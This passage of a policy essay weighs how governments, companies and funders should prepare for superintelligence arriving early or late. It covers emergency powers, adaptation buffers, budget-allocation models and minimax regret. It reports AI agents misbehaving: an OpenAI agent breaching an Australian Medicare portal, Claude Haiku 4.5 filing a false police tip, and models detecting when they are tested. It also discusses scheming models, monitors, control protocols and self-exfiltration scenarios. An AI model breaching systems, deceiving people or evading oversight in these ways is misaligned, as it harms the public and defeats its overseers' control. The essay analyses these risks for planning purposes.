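New laws can also be quick if the crisis is bad enough. In September 2008, with banks failing, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion, and the president signed the bill thirteen days later. The law mostly gave an existing department money and discretion. Reforms meant to prevent another crisis took far longer. The Obama administration proposed them in June 2009, Congress passed them in July 2010, and banks did not have to comply fully with one central part, the Volcker rule, until July 2015.

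Fast action also has drawbacks. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the flaws this bypass exposed. An AI company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic.

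The speed of the June directive may also have changed how other companies behave. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later at the government's request and received approval for a broad release in July. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still not public in October. Conner wrote both pieces, and the think tank opposes the administration, but many of the dates come from company and government announcements.

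Emergency powers are therefore a real preparation with a very short d, if the legal authority already exists and the thing to be stopped can be switched off. They help much less with anything that somebody has to build. The White House has also begun to set short deadlines for companies. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A company can sign a contract in four weeks, but a competent safety audit will probably take longer.

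### How ready governments and companies are now

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is the broadest official review of the evidence. More than a hundred experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations. They counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company will handle dangerous capabilities. The experts also warned that tests before release do not reliably show how a model will behave in use, which they call an "evaluation gap", and that models have become better at telling when they are being tested.

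The report draws its strength from published research and the agreement of many people, but both take time, so its evidence predates Mythos, the June directive and the year's incidents. It makes no policy recommendations and does not estimate when any country will be ready.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is more direct. Independent experts give each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance, using public documents and questionnaire answers that the institute collects. The December 2025 edition compared eight companies on 35 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people.

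The low grade for existential safety is informative because a company with a good plan would have good reason to publish it. The other grades are harder to interpret. A company can raise its score by disclosing more without becoming safer, and it may lose marks for keeping security measures secret. The grades could also be biased, even though the reviewers grade independently, because the institute chooses the indicators and reviewers and campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions.

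An average can also hide the one weakness that matters. On the usual American scale, a company with a B (3.0) in five areas and an F (0) in the sixth averages

(5 × 3.0 + 0) / 6 = 2.5,

which falls between a C+ and a B−. If the F is for existential safety, the company is not moderately prepared for superintelligence. It has no credible plan, and good grades elsewhere do not make up for that.

A planner can't tell from either document whether preparations will be finished in time, because that depends on how fast they are improving and what level they need to reach. A company with a D that improves by a grade every six months is in a very different position from one that has had a D for two years. Companies' grades also don't show whether a regulator has enough staff or whether ministers would know whom to call, and real incidents are a better test of that.

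### Two incidents as tests of response time

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

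In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam, so it did little harm. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

The time needed to respond to an incident has four parts:

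response time = detection + reporting + decision + action.

In the Fable case the government already knew about the problem, and the last part took hours. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases the first two parts alone took two to three months. If either of those two incidents had been serious, a government that can switch off a model in a day would still have responded months late.

People might have reacted faster to something more alarming. But the public knows only about incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and those still unnoticed have already gone undetected for longer. These delays would matter far more during a fast transition. In the fastest case in Davidson and Houlden's model, shown earlier, three years of AI progress take three and a half months, only slightly longer than the Australian government took to learn of the Medicare breach.

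Companies could shorten the delay by keeping better logs of what their agents do on outside systems, and governments could set a deadline for reporting and name an office to receive the reports. Neither step requires a treaty or a new research field, and both could start within months. They are among the few preparations that still fit the shortest forecasts.

### The adaptation buffer

Some dangers come from the spread of a capability more than from its first appearance. A company can restrict a new model that is good at hacking, but eventually someone will release an equally good one for anyone to download. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

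Toner developed the idea as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a gaming chip in a couple of years. Trying to deny everyone that capability would therefore require increasingly intrusive surveillance and would still eventually fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should adapt to advanced AI as well as try to limit what it can do.

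In Toner's examples, governments could use the buffer to help power and water companies improve their cybersecurity, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. They can lengthen it by delaying the spread of a capability somewhat, or by forecasting the capability before it arrives. If w is the warning time before the capability reaches the frontier and L is the lag before it becomes widely available, a defensive measure that needs time d will be ready only if

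d < w + L.

Suppose a utility needs two years to replace its vulnerable systems and L is five months. Somebody would have to convince it to start 19 months before the first dangerous model existed.

The lag can be measured for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on a general index of ability with those of the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

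The buffer was shorter than 93 days, however. It ended for that level of ability when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after the closed model reached that score. The open-weight leader then went the other 29 days without improving. Other major releases that Raschka examined came 71 to 175 days after a closed model with the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons instead and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

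The lag has been longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The best open-weight model at the time matched the top closed models from six to seven months before (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so this figure probably overstates the buffer too.

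Two cases suggest that a model with comparable skills follows in four to five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before the release of GLM-5.3, which has comparable skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found similar performance in three simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, about five months later. In July the institute had estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025.

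Anthropic tried to use the April buffer by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this helped the defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if people think its cautious release succeeded. Finding a vulnerability is also only the first step in fixing it. When GLM-5.3 arrived, simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated attacks.

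Publishing a software fix can even help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and compromised six recent versions of Firefox. An attack that could read files from a visitor's computer cost about $1,000 in computing. Defenders therefore need to use the buffer to distribute fixes quickly as well as to find flaws.

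Every preparation in the table takes far longer than a buffer of two to seven months. That can be enough time to patch software, share a model with defenders or issue an emergency order, but an order like the one in June would be useless against a model that people have already downloaded. The buffer may also help less as progress speeds up. If AI improves twice as fast and the lag stays at five months, defenders have the same five months to prepare for twice as large a jump.

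Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail if several threats arrive together within a few years, and does not present the buffer as protection against AI that its developers cannot control. That danger begins in whichever laboratory has the best model, before the model's capabilities have spread.

### The test for an early, a middle and a late arrival

Suppose that the transition could start at the end of 2027, 2031 or 2041. The early date is in line with the AI Futures Project's November forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the late one is close to Erdil's median for full automation. If governments and companies decide on every measure at the end of 2026 and each takes as long as the table suggests, the results are:

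| Preparation | Ready | Transition starts end of 2027 | End of 2031 | End of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under existing law | Within weeks | In time | In time | In time |
| US frontier AI law | Mid-2029 | 1½ years late | 2½ years to spare | 12½ years to spare |
| Tools to verify an AI agreement | End of 2029 | 2 years late | 2 years to spare | 12 years to spare |
| Security against the most capable states | End of 2031 | 4 years late | Nothing to spare | 10 years to spare |
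| Law on the EU's timetable | Early 2032 | 4¼ years late | 3 months late | 9¾ years to spare |
| New research field | Mid-2032 | 4½ years late | 6 months late | 9½ years to spare |
| Treaty on the INF timetable | Mid-2033 | 5½ years late | 1½ years late | 8½ years to spare |

If superintelligence arrives by the early date, almost nothing that still has to be built will be ready. Governments and companies will have to rely on their existing powers, staff and methods. The EU can already enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and Congress could pass the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act before the rest of the act. Companies can install partial security, and researchers can produce more results in existing fields.

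Starting now makes the most difference for the middle date. The EU-style law and the research field miss it by six months or less, so a modest speed-up would get them done in time, while starting the security work a year later would make it a year late. If negotiators wait for the verification tools and then take as long as they did for New START, the treaty will need almost five years. It could be ready in about three if they start at the same time as the engineers. Security probably has to be in place before the transition starts, so even five years would be too slow.

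Everything in the table is ready by 2041, and the harder task would be keeping it useful until then. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026. The EU's AI law needed new rules before it had passed. A law written in 2027 for that year's AI systems could be just as out of date by 2041 unless legislators give somebody the power and staff to revise it.

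## Divide effort between early and late arrival

Early and late arrival of superintelligence require different preparations, and no planner has the resources to prepare fully for both. A planner who thinks either is possible therefore has to decide how much money, how many people and how much political attention to devote to each.

### Why some work should wait

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), starts with a reason to wait. People see distant problems less clearly than near ones, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone could spend ten years on one way of making AI safe and then find that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

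Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early improves everything that follows. A degree or a better-run organisation brings benefits in every remaining year. Recruitment compounds, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could bring in a hundred hours of work later. Early work on direction or growth could plausibly produce ten times as much value.

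Some research also has to start early because its stages must be done in order, so hiring more people at the end doesn't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this reason, since examples from business suggested a head start of at most a couple of years. But mechanistic interpretability took five and a half years to be used in a model's safety tests, which suggests that research can need longer.

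Ord therefore advised spending more of the next decade's effort on setting direction and building capacity, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. Money, political influence and committed people were the safest kinds of capacity to build, because all three can be used for whatever turns out to matter. Ord made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or persuade academics to take the subject seriously.

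This advice depended on having time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then about 25 years away. A planner who takes 2027 seriously as an arrival date can already see which companies and methods are likely to be involved, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait. Resources also have less time to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a source of much AI safety funding, at 10% to 25% a year. Resources growing at those rates multiply by 1.6 to 3.1 over five years. If they become useless once AI arrives, and returns don't diminish, investing them for five years beats using them now only if the chance that AI hasn't arrived by then is above 62% at the slower rate or 33% at the faster one.

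### Why an early date deserves more than its probability

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do more specific research straight away. If AI arrives in forty years, many people will have had time to prepare for it, but if it arrives soon, only the people working now will have. Preparation for early arrival therefore gets less work in total, and an extra year of work on it achieves more.

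How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years raises the chance of success from zero to one third. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it to two thirds, but takes ten times as much additional work. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of effort, so the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total so far.

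Cotton-Barratt compared arrival within twenty years (S) with arrival in the fifty years after that (L):

value of extra work on S ÷ value of extra work on L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

Here p is the probability of each, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work the problem will receive before anyone needs the answer. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and their medians give

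0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Although they thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely, extra work on it was worth about three times as much.

A second version of the model favours work on late arrival. It assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so adding 1% to the field today leaves it 1% larger from then on. The same effort makes more difference to a problem that has received little work. On the median estimate, the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. This is a reason to work on early arrival, but it doesn't offset the lower probability of early arrival (0.22 × 3 = 0.66), so extra work on late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much.

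Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions. Each estimate came from only five to eight people, who disagreed so much that swapping one person's figures for another's could reverse the answer. Their estimates of r_L / r_S alone ranged from 1.4 to 30.

Forecasts have shortened since then. If someone now thinks arrival within twenty years is as likely as later arrival, the first term rises from 0.22 to 1. With the other medians unchanged, the two versions give ratios of 15 and 3, so both favour work on early arrival. The true ratios are probably smaller, because far more people now work on scenarios in which AI arrives soon.

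### A rule for dividing a budget

These ratios show whether the next unit of effort would do more good if spent on early or late arrival. The advantage shrinks as more people work on the favored case, so the best division is the one at which an extra unit would do equal good on either.

Let x_i be the share of effort aimed at period i, p_i the chance of arrival then, and k_i how much each doubling of effort would achieve in that case. With logarithmic returns, the planner wants to maximise the sum of p_i × k_i × log(x_i), with shares that add up to 1. A little more effort on period i adds value in proportion to p_i × k_i / x_i. At the best division this is equal for every period, since otherwise moving effort would help. Therefore

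x_i = p_i k_i / (sum of p × k over all periods).

Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance, late arrival has a 70% chance, and early work is twice as effective. The early share is

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.3 ≈ 46%.

Other figures give other shares for early arrival:

| Chance of early arrival | Early work equally effective | Twice as effective | Three times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
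| 10% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 82% |

"Twice as effective" here means that each doubling of effort reduces the risk by twice as much. If one early researcher instead did the work of two, the division of effort would stay the same, because log(2x) = log 2 + log x, and the added log 2 doesn't depend on how the planner divides the budget.

The rule gives every period some effort because it assumes the first units of effort are very valuable. That is reasonable for research, but half a treaty may be worth nothing, so a planner should fund all-or-nothing projects fully or not at all. The shares apply to everybody's combined effort. If 60 of a field's 100 researchers already work on early arrival and the right share is 46%, a funder who can hire ten more should put all ten on late arrival.

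Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* uses the same arithmetic but replaces the chance of arrival with the share of important decisions that fall in each period. People will make some of those decisions before any given milestone and some after it. The shares are Ryan Greenblatt's rough figures, and the effectiveness multipliers come from a survey that asked a slightly different question.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Effectiveness of work | Share of effort |
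|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

In Multiplier's example, a person could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Counting decisions alone, going straight into a job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the multipliers, the job scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63.

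The result depends heavily on the multipliers, which Multiplier says may be totally wrong. Changing the multipliers from 3 and ⅓ to 1.5 and ⅔ cuts the share for the years before 2029 from 44% to 24%.

### How fast to spend the money

Unlike a researcher's time, a funder's money can be invested now and spent later, when the problem is clearer. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence make the world better prepared, and the chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

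The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and 8.5% later. Doubling a year's spending on research adds only 23% more to the stock of research. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, partly because the companies that listen today may not be the ones that build AGI. A discount rate of 2% a year accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

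The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year. The best spending rate rises when AGI is expected sooner, however difficult safety is, and it rises most when safety is hard. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, a funder can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is near, the funder can't wait that long. Expecting a clear warning shortly before AGI also raised the best rate, which surprised Cook and Corlouer.

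A planner whose median arrival date is now two or three years away is outside the tested range. The pattern suggests spending more than a third of the money each year, but it is hard to spend money well that quickly. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before an early arrival, because new projects need time to find and train staff.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it poorly represents research funded by others. The funder in the model also can't delay AGI, although that is one of the main things influence might achieve. The model has about forty inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them.

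The $4 billion estimate was out of date within three weeks, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from about 32% to 22%. Assuming a steady growth rate leaves out the risk that savings disappear, which is a reason to spend sooner.

A funder doesn't need a very precise forecast to choose a spending rate. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, combined a short forecast (median 2027) with a longer one (median 2039). Moving the weight on the short forecast from 40% to 60% made very little difference. Correcting a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast raised the modelled value by roughly 20% to 40%. The gains were largest when safety was hard and the funder had been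 wrongly confident in the short forecast.

### Projects that take five years

In the 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord defends slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Faster options usually achieve more over three years, but slow projects can grow a great deal over ten or twenty. In 2009, for example, Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance, an idea unfamiliar to Ord ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners.

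Ord's five-year book kept 80% of its value at a one in five chance that AI arrives first. A reader who puts that chance at 60% should count only 40%:

V × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4V.

On Ord's figure, the book has to be 1.25 times as good as an alternative that pays off immediately, and on the other reader's figure, 2.5 times as good. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the next, so some slow projects meet even the higher requirement. He guesses that about half of the best options that take five to ten years would still be best after allowing for AI, though fewer would at a 60% chance of early arrival.

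An unfinished project may still be worth something. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand incomplete alignment research to later AI systems to continue. If a research programme keeps a quarter of its value when AI arrives first, its expected value for the second reader is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of its full value. A half-negotiated treaty would probably keep much less of its value.

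### The case for each date

People who favour planning for early arrival argue that the world is least ready for it and that few people are preparing for it. If AI takes longer, world leaders will probably pay attention and existing efforts will have time to succeed. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because the likely companies, techniques and political leaders are already known. Some of the work keeps its value if AI comes late, since researchers who prepare for 2027 can move on to other problems in 2030.

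Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect this work partly to avoid embarrassment. If AI doesn't arrive soon, years of preparation will look wasted, even if the chance of early arrival justified them.

The case for preparing for late arrival is that fields, institutions and savings would have time to compound, and people would understand the problem better. Forethought adds that outreach to students, support for junior politicians and a safety community in China are all more valuable if superintelligence arrives later. The world could also be very different by then. Ord imagines that by 2035 other companies might lead after a financial crash, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have led the public to demand laws that seem impossible today.

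People planning for late arrival should be more open to ideas that would fail now and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever holds power today. They should also avoid statements that would discredit them if superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2030. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily.

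Forethought argues that both sides should also consider how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Two researchers separately estimated how much better that future would be if AI research were automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. One estimated 29% and the other 54%. A sudden early transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. The estimated value falls again by 2045, mainly because the researchers expect authoritarian governments to have more influence. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed the ranking of the dates.

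On those estimates, people trying to prevent a takeover should plan for arrival in 2027 rather than 2035 if they could reduce the risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case. This threshold doesn't account for how likely each date is. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet it. It suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, and that people trying to improve the world after a safe transition focus on 2045.

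Much of the disagreement is therefore about different resources. Skilled people can be useful at once, while large sums take longer to spend well. Political attention can't be saved, and false alarms can use it up, but a crisis can create it quickly, as Claude Mythos did in 2026. A sensible way to use that attention now is to secure powers and procedures that would work within months, while others draft the slower reforms.

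### What a short plan contains

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a practical example of preparing for early arrival. The plan is for a hypothetical company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any plan that delays it by no more than three months. It assumes no scientific breakthroughs in safety, no major treaty and no large new laws in the United States or Britain.

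It has two minimum goals. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company must protect its model weights to at least the fourth of RAND's five security levels. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must also not be successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. If the company meets both goals, it can use that AI to help make the next one safe.

To meet those goals, Hobbhahn argues that developers should keep a model's written reasoning readable and accurate about what causes its actions, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses five times as expensive. Monitors can then check both the reasoning and the actions. If the reasoning becomes unreliable, the company has to depend on control, which means procedures designed to prevent harm even from a model that is scheming. His other top priorities are better tests,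 more research on scheming and strong security.

Fundamental research, published safety plans and a safety-first culture come next. Hobbhahn doubts that a company could build a good enough culture in time, and would settle for leaders who agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause. Companies probably can't reach the highest level of security within two or three years either.

One commenter on Hobbhahn's post objected that a company could omit one of these defences and still succeed. Someone conceded in reply that omitting one would make the risk unacceptably high, rather than make catastrophe very likely. Another commenter noted that the plan left out governments, and suggested showing officials dangerous capabilities, preparing for emergencies and drafting proposals in case leaders suddenly became worried. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 makes that omission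 look more serious, because it showed that officials can act within the time such a plan allows.

### Measures by payoff date

The table sorts governance measures by when they would start to help, using the preparation times estimated earlier. Measures listed under "any date" can start helping soon and stay useful if AI arrives late.

| Pays off | Measure | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late |
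|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | Monitoring of AI agents inside companies | Could catch sabotage by the first AI researchers | Needs rebuilding as AI methods change |
| Within a year | Demonstrations and briefings for senior officials | Help them use existing powers in time | Lose value as officials leave |
| Within a year | Company leaders' agreement on when to pause | Saves time in a crisis | May not bind new leaders or companies |
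| Within five years | Frontier AI law with a well-staffed testing agency | Mostly too late, except for emergency powers | Gives regulators years of experience |
| Within five years | Tools to verify an international agreement | Too late | Make a treaty easier to enforce |
| Within five years | Security against the most capable states | Only partly finished | Protects models if companies keep it up to date |
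| Any date | Deadline and named office for incident reports | Cuts delays that now last months | Builds a record of what goes wrong |
| Any date | Emergency bills, drafted and regularly revised | Ready if a crisis creates support | Ready for a later crisis |
| Any date | Officials trained to use and assess AI | Better decisions under pressure | A larger pool of experienced staff |

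## Choose when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A planner needs a probability for each arrival date to divide a budget by expected value. In the earlier mixture of a short and a long forecast, the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) within five years rose from 22% to 66% when the weight on the short forecast rose from 20% to 80%. Reasonable people could defend either weight. They also disagree about the underlying model, including whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence.

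Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. An insurer can estimate from past fires roughly how many houses will burn down next year, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who for this reason call estimates of the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful". Forecasts still contain some information, because METR's measurements gave careful forecasters good reason to change theirs in November, but they may be too unreliable to base a whole plan on.

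### Test plans against many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, starts with several plans, whereas analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the plan that suits it best. A computer model runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures with different assumptions. The analysts find the combinations of assumptions under which a plan does badly, change the plan to cope with them, and run it again. The people deciding consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining bad cases would have to be before they preferred another plan. Two people with very different forecasts may give the same answer to that question.

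An early example is *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), by Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes, which compared three climate policies. One did little about emissions, one stabilised them, and one changed course as evidence came in about damage and costs. Each fixed policy did well where its assumptions held but could fail severely elsewhere. The adaptive policy avoided the severe failures, which the authors said was no surprise. Governments have decades to notice and correct mistakes in climate policy, but if the transition to superintelligence lasts four months, an adaptive plan can be changed only before the transition starts.

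*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this approach to AI companies' safety policies. The argument is conceptual, and Mengesha did not run any plans through a model. The leading companies have internal triggers that require stronger safeguards when an AI model reaches a given ability, but their policies have no agreed response to cases that span more than one of their categories. For example, an AI model might copy itself out of a company's control and then fail to improve itself, or a cyberattack might disable safety systems in biological laboratories.

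Mengesha proposes a registry of responses. A public authority would write a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans for what they would do in each one, when, and with what resources. They could do this even if they disagreed about how likely each scenario was. The authority could then check the plans for gaps and duplicated effort.

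Knowing each other's plans might also make people more willing to prepare. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pay into a common fund to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Companies might resist filing plans because vagueness preserves their bargaining power, so Mengesha suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act as promised. The registry could show that nobody is responsible for a necessary step, but finding out which plan holds up best would still require the simulations.

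### Compare plans by regret

In this invented example, a government can choose a crash programme of measures that work within a year, slow institution-building, or a mixture of the two. The scores measure how much good each plan does if superintelligence arrives within five years ("early") or later ("late").

| Plan | Score if early | Score if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
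|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 10 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Slow institution-building | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed plan | 7 | 24 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available in the same future. If superintelligence arrives late, for instance, the crash programme scores 12 and the best plan scores 30, so the crash programme's regret is 18. Under minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the planner chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. The planner can apply this rule without probabilities, and here it selects the mixed plan.

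Expected value does need them. If the chance of early arrival is p, the expected scores are

crash programme: 12 − 2p
slow institution-building: 30 − 30p
mixed plan: 24 − 17p.

The mixed plan beats slow institution-building only if p is above 6/13, or about 46%, and beats the crash programme only if p is below 80%. The two methods therefore agree only when p is between those figures.

Rough probabilities can still narrow the choice. If the chance of early arrival could be anything from 22% to 66%, the crash programme is never the best choice, since it needs at least 80%. The choice between the other two plans remains open, because the mixed plan has the higher expected value above 46% and slow institution-building has the higher expected value below it. Without the crash programme, the best score for early arrival is the mixed plan's 7. Slow institution-building then has a largest regret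 of 7, against 6 for the mixed plan, so the mixed plan is still slightly better by this measure.

### Ord's objection

In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord complains that people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if transformative AI arrived first. He says that no textbook on rationality recommends asking whether "I feel like a chump". His example is an author who has finished a manuscript and is waiting for the publisher to print it when transformative AI arrives. The author would feel terrible, but writing the book might still have been the right decision.

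Decision theory textbooks discuss minimax regret, but there "regret" means lost results, not a feeling. Ord's complaint that people sacrifice impact to avoid regret can still apply. At his one in five chance of early arrival, slow institution-building has an expected score of 24 and the mixed plan has 20.6. A planner who follows minimax regret and chooses the mixed plan therefore gives up 3.4 units, or 14% of the expected impact.

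The rule can do worse than this by choosing a plan that no forecast could justify. Suppose that half-built measures work badly in a crisis, so the mixed plan scores only 3 if superintelligence arrives early. Its largest regret rises to 7, which is still the smallest of the three, so the rule still chooses it. But at every possible value of p, one of the other two plans now has a higher expected score.

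Another defect is that adding a plan the planner rejects can change the choice among the other plans. This happens if the mixed plan's early score goes back to 7 and the government considers a fourth plan. The fourth plan relies entirely on a single world institution and scores −5 if superintelligence arrives early and 40 if it arrives late. The planner rejects it because its largest regret is 15. But the best late score is now 40, which raises the mixed plan's largest regret to 16, while the largest regret for slow institution-building stays at 10. The planner therefore switches from the mixed plan to slow institution-building. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this kind of objection in the 1950s.

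People who distrust the probabilities can reply that the 3.4 units are a real loss only if Ord's estimate of one in five is right, and that estimate predates METR's November report. If the true chance were 80%, a planner who trusted Ord's estimate and chose slow institution-building would lose 4.4 units compared with the mixed plan. Whatever the true chance, the mixed plan's expected score is at most 6 units below the best available, while the shortfall can reach 10 for slow institution-building and 18 for the crash programme.

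In Ord's example, minimax regret and expected value mostly agree. Suppose an alternative project is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, and a book is worth b if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The book's largest regret is 1 and the alternative's is b − 1, so minimax regret favours the book if b is more than 2. Expected value favours it if b is more than 1.25, as calculated earlier. The two methods give different answers only when b is between 1.25 and 2, and Ord says that slow projects often promise ten times as much as quick ones, which is well above this range.

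Ord's objection is strong when the same plan is best under every credible probability, because a planner who follows minimax regret instead gives up impact for no good reason. When different plans are best under different credible probabilities, minimax regret is a reasonable way to choose among the remaining plans.

### Precaution and the cost of being wrong

The example scores failure to prepare for early arrival as 0, but many people in this debate fear a permanent catastrophe. The precautionary principle addresses such cases. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

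Suppose that slow institution-building scores −100 if superintelligence arrives early, and the other scores stay the same. It then has a higher expected score than the mixed plan only if

30 − 130p > 24 − 17p,

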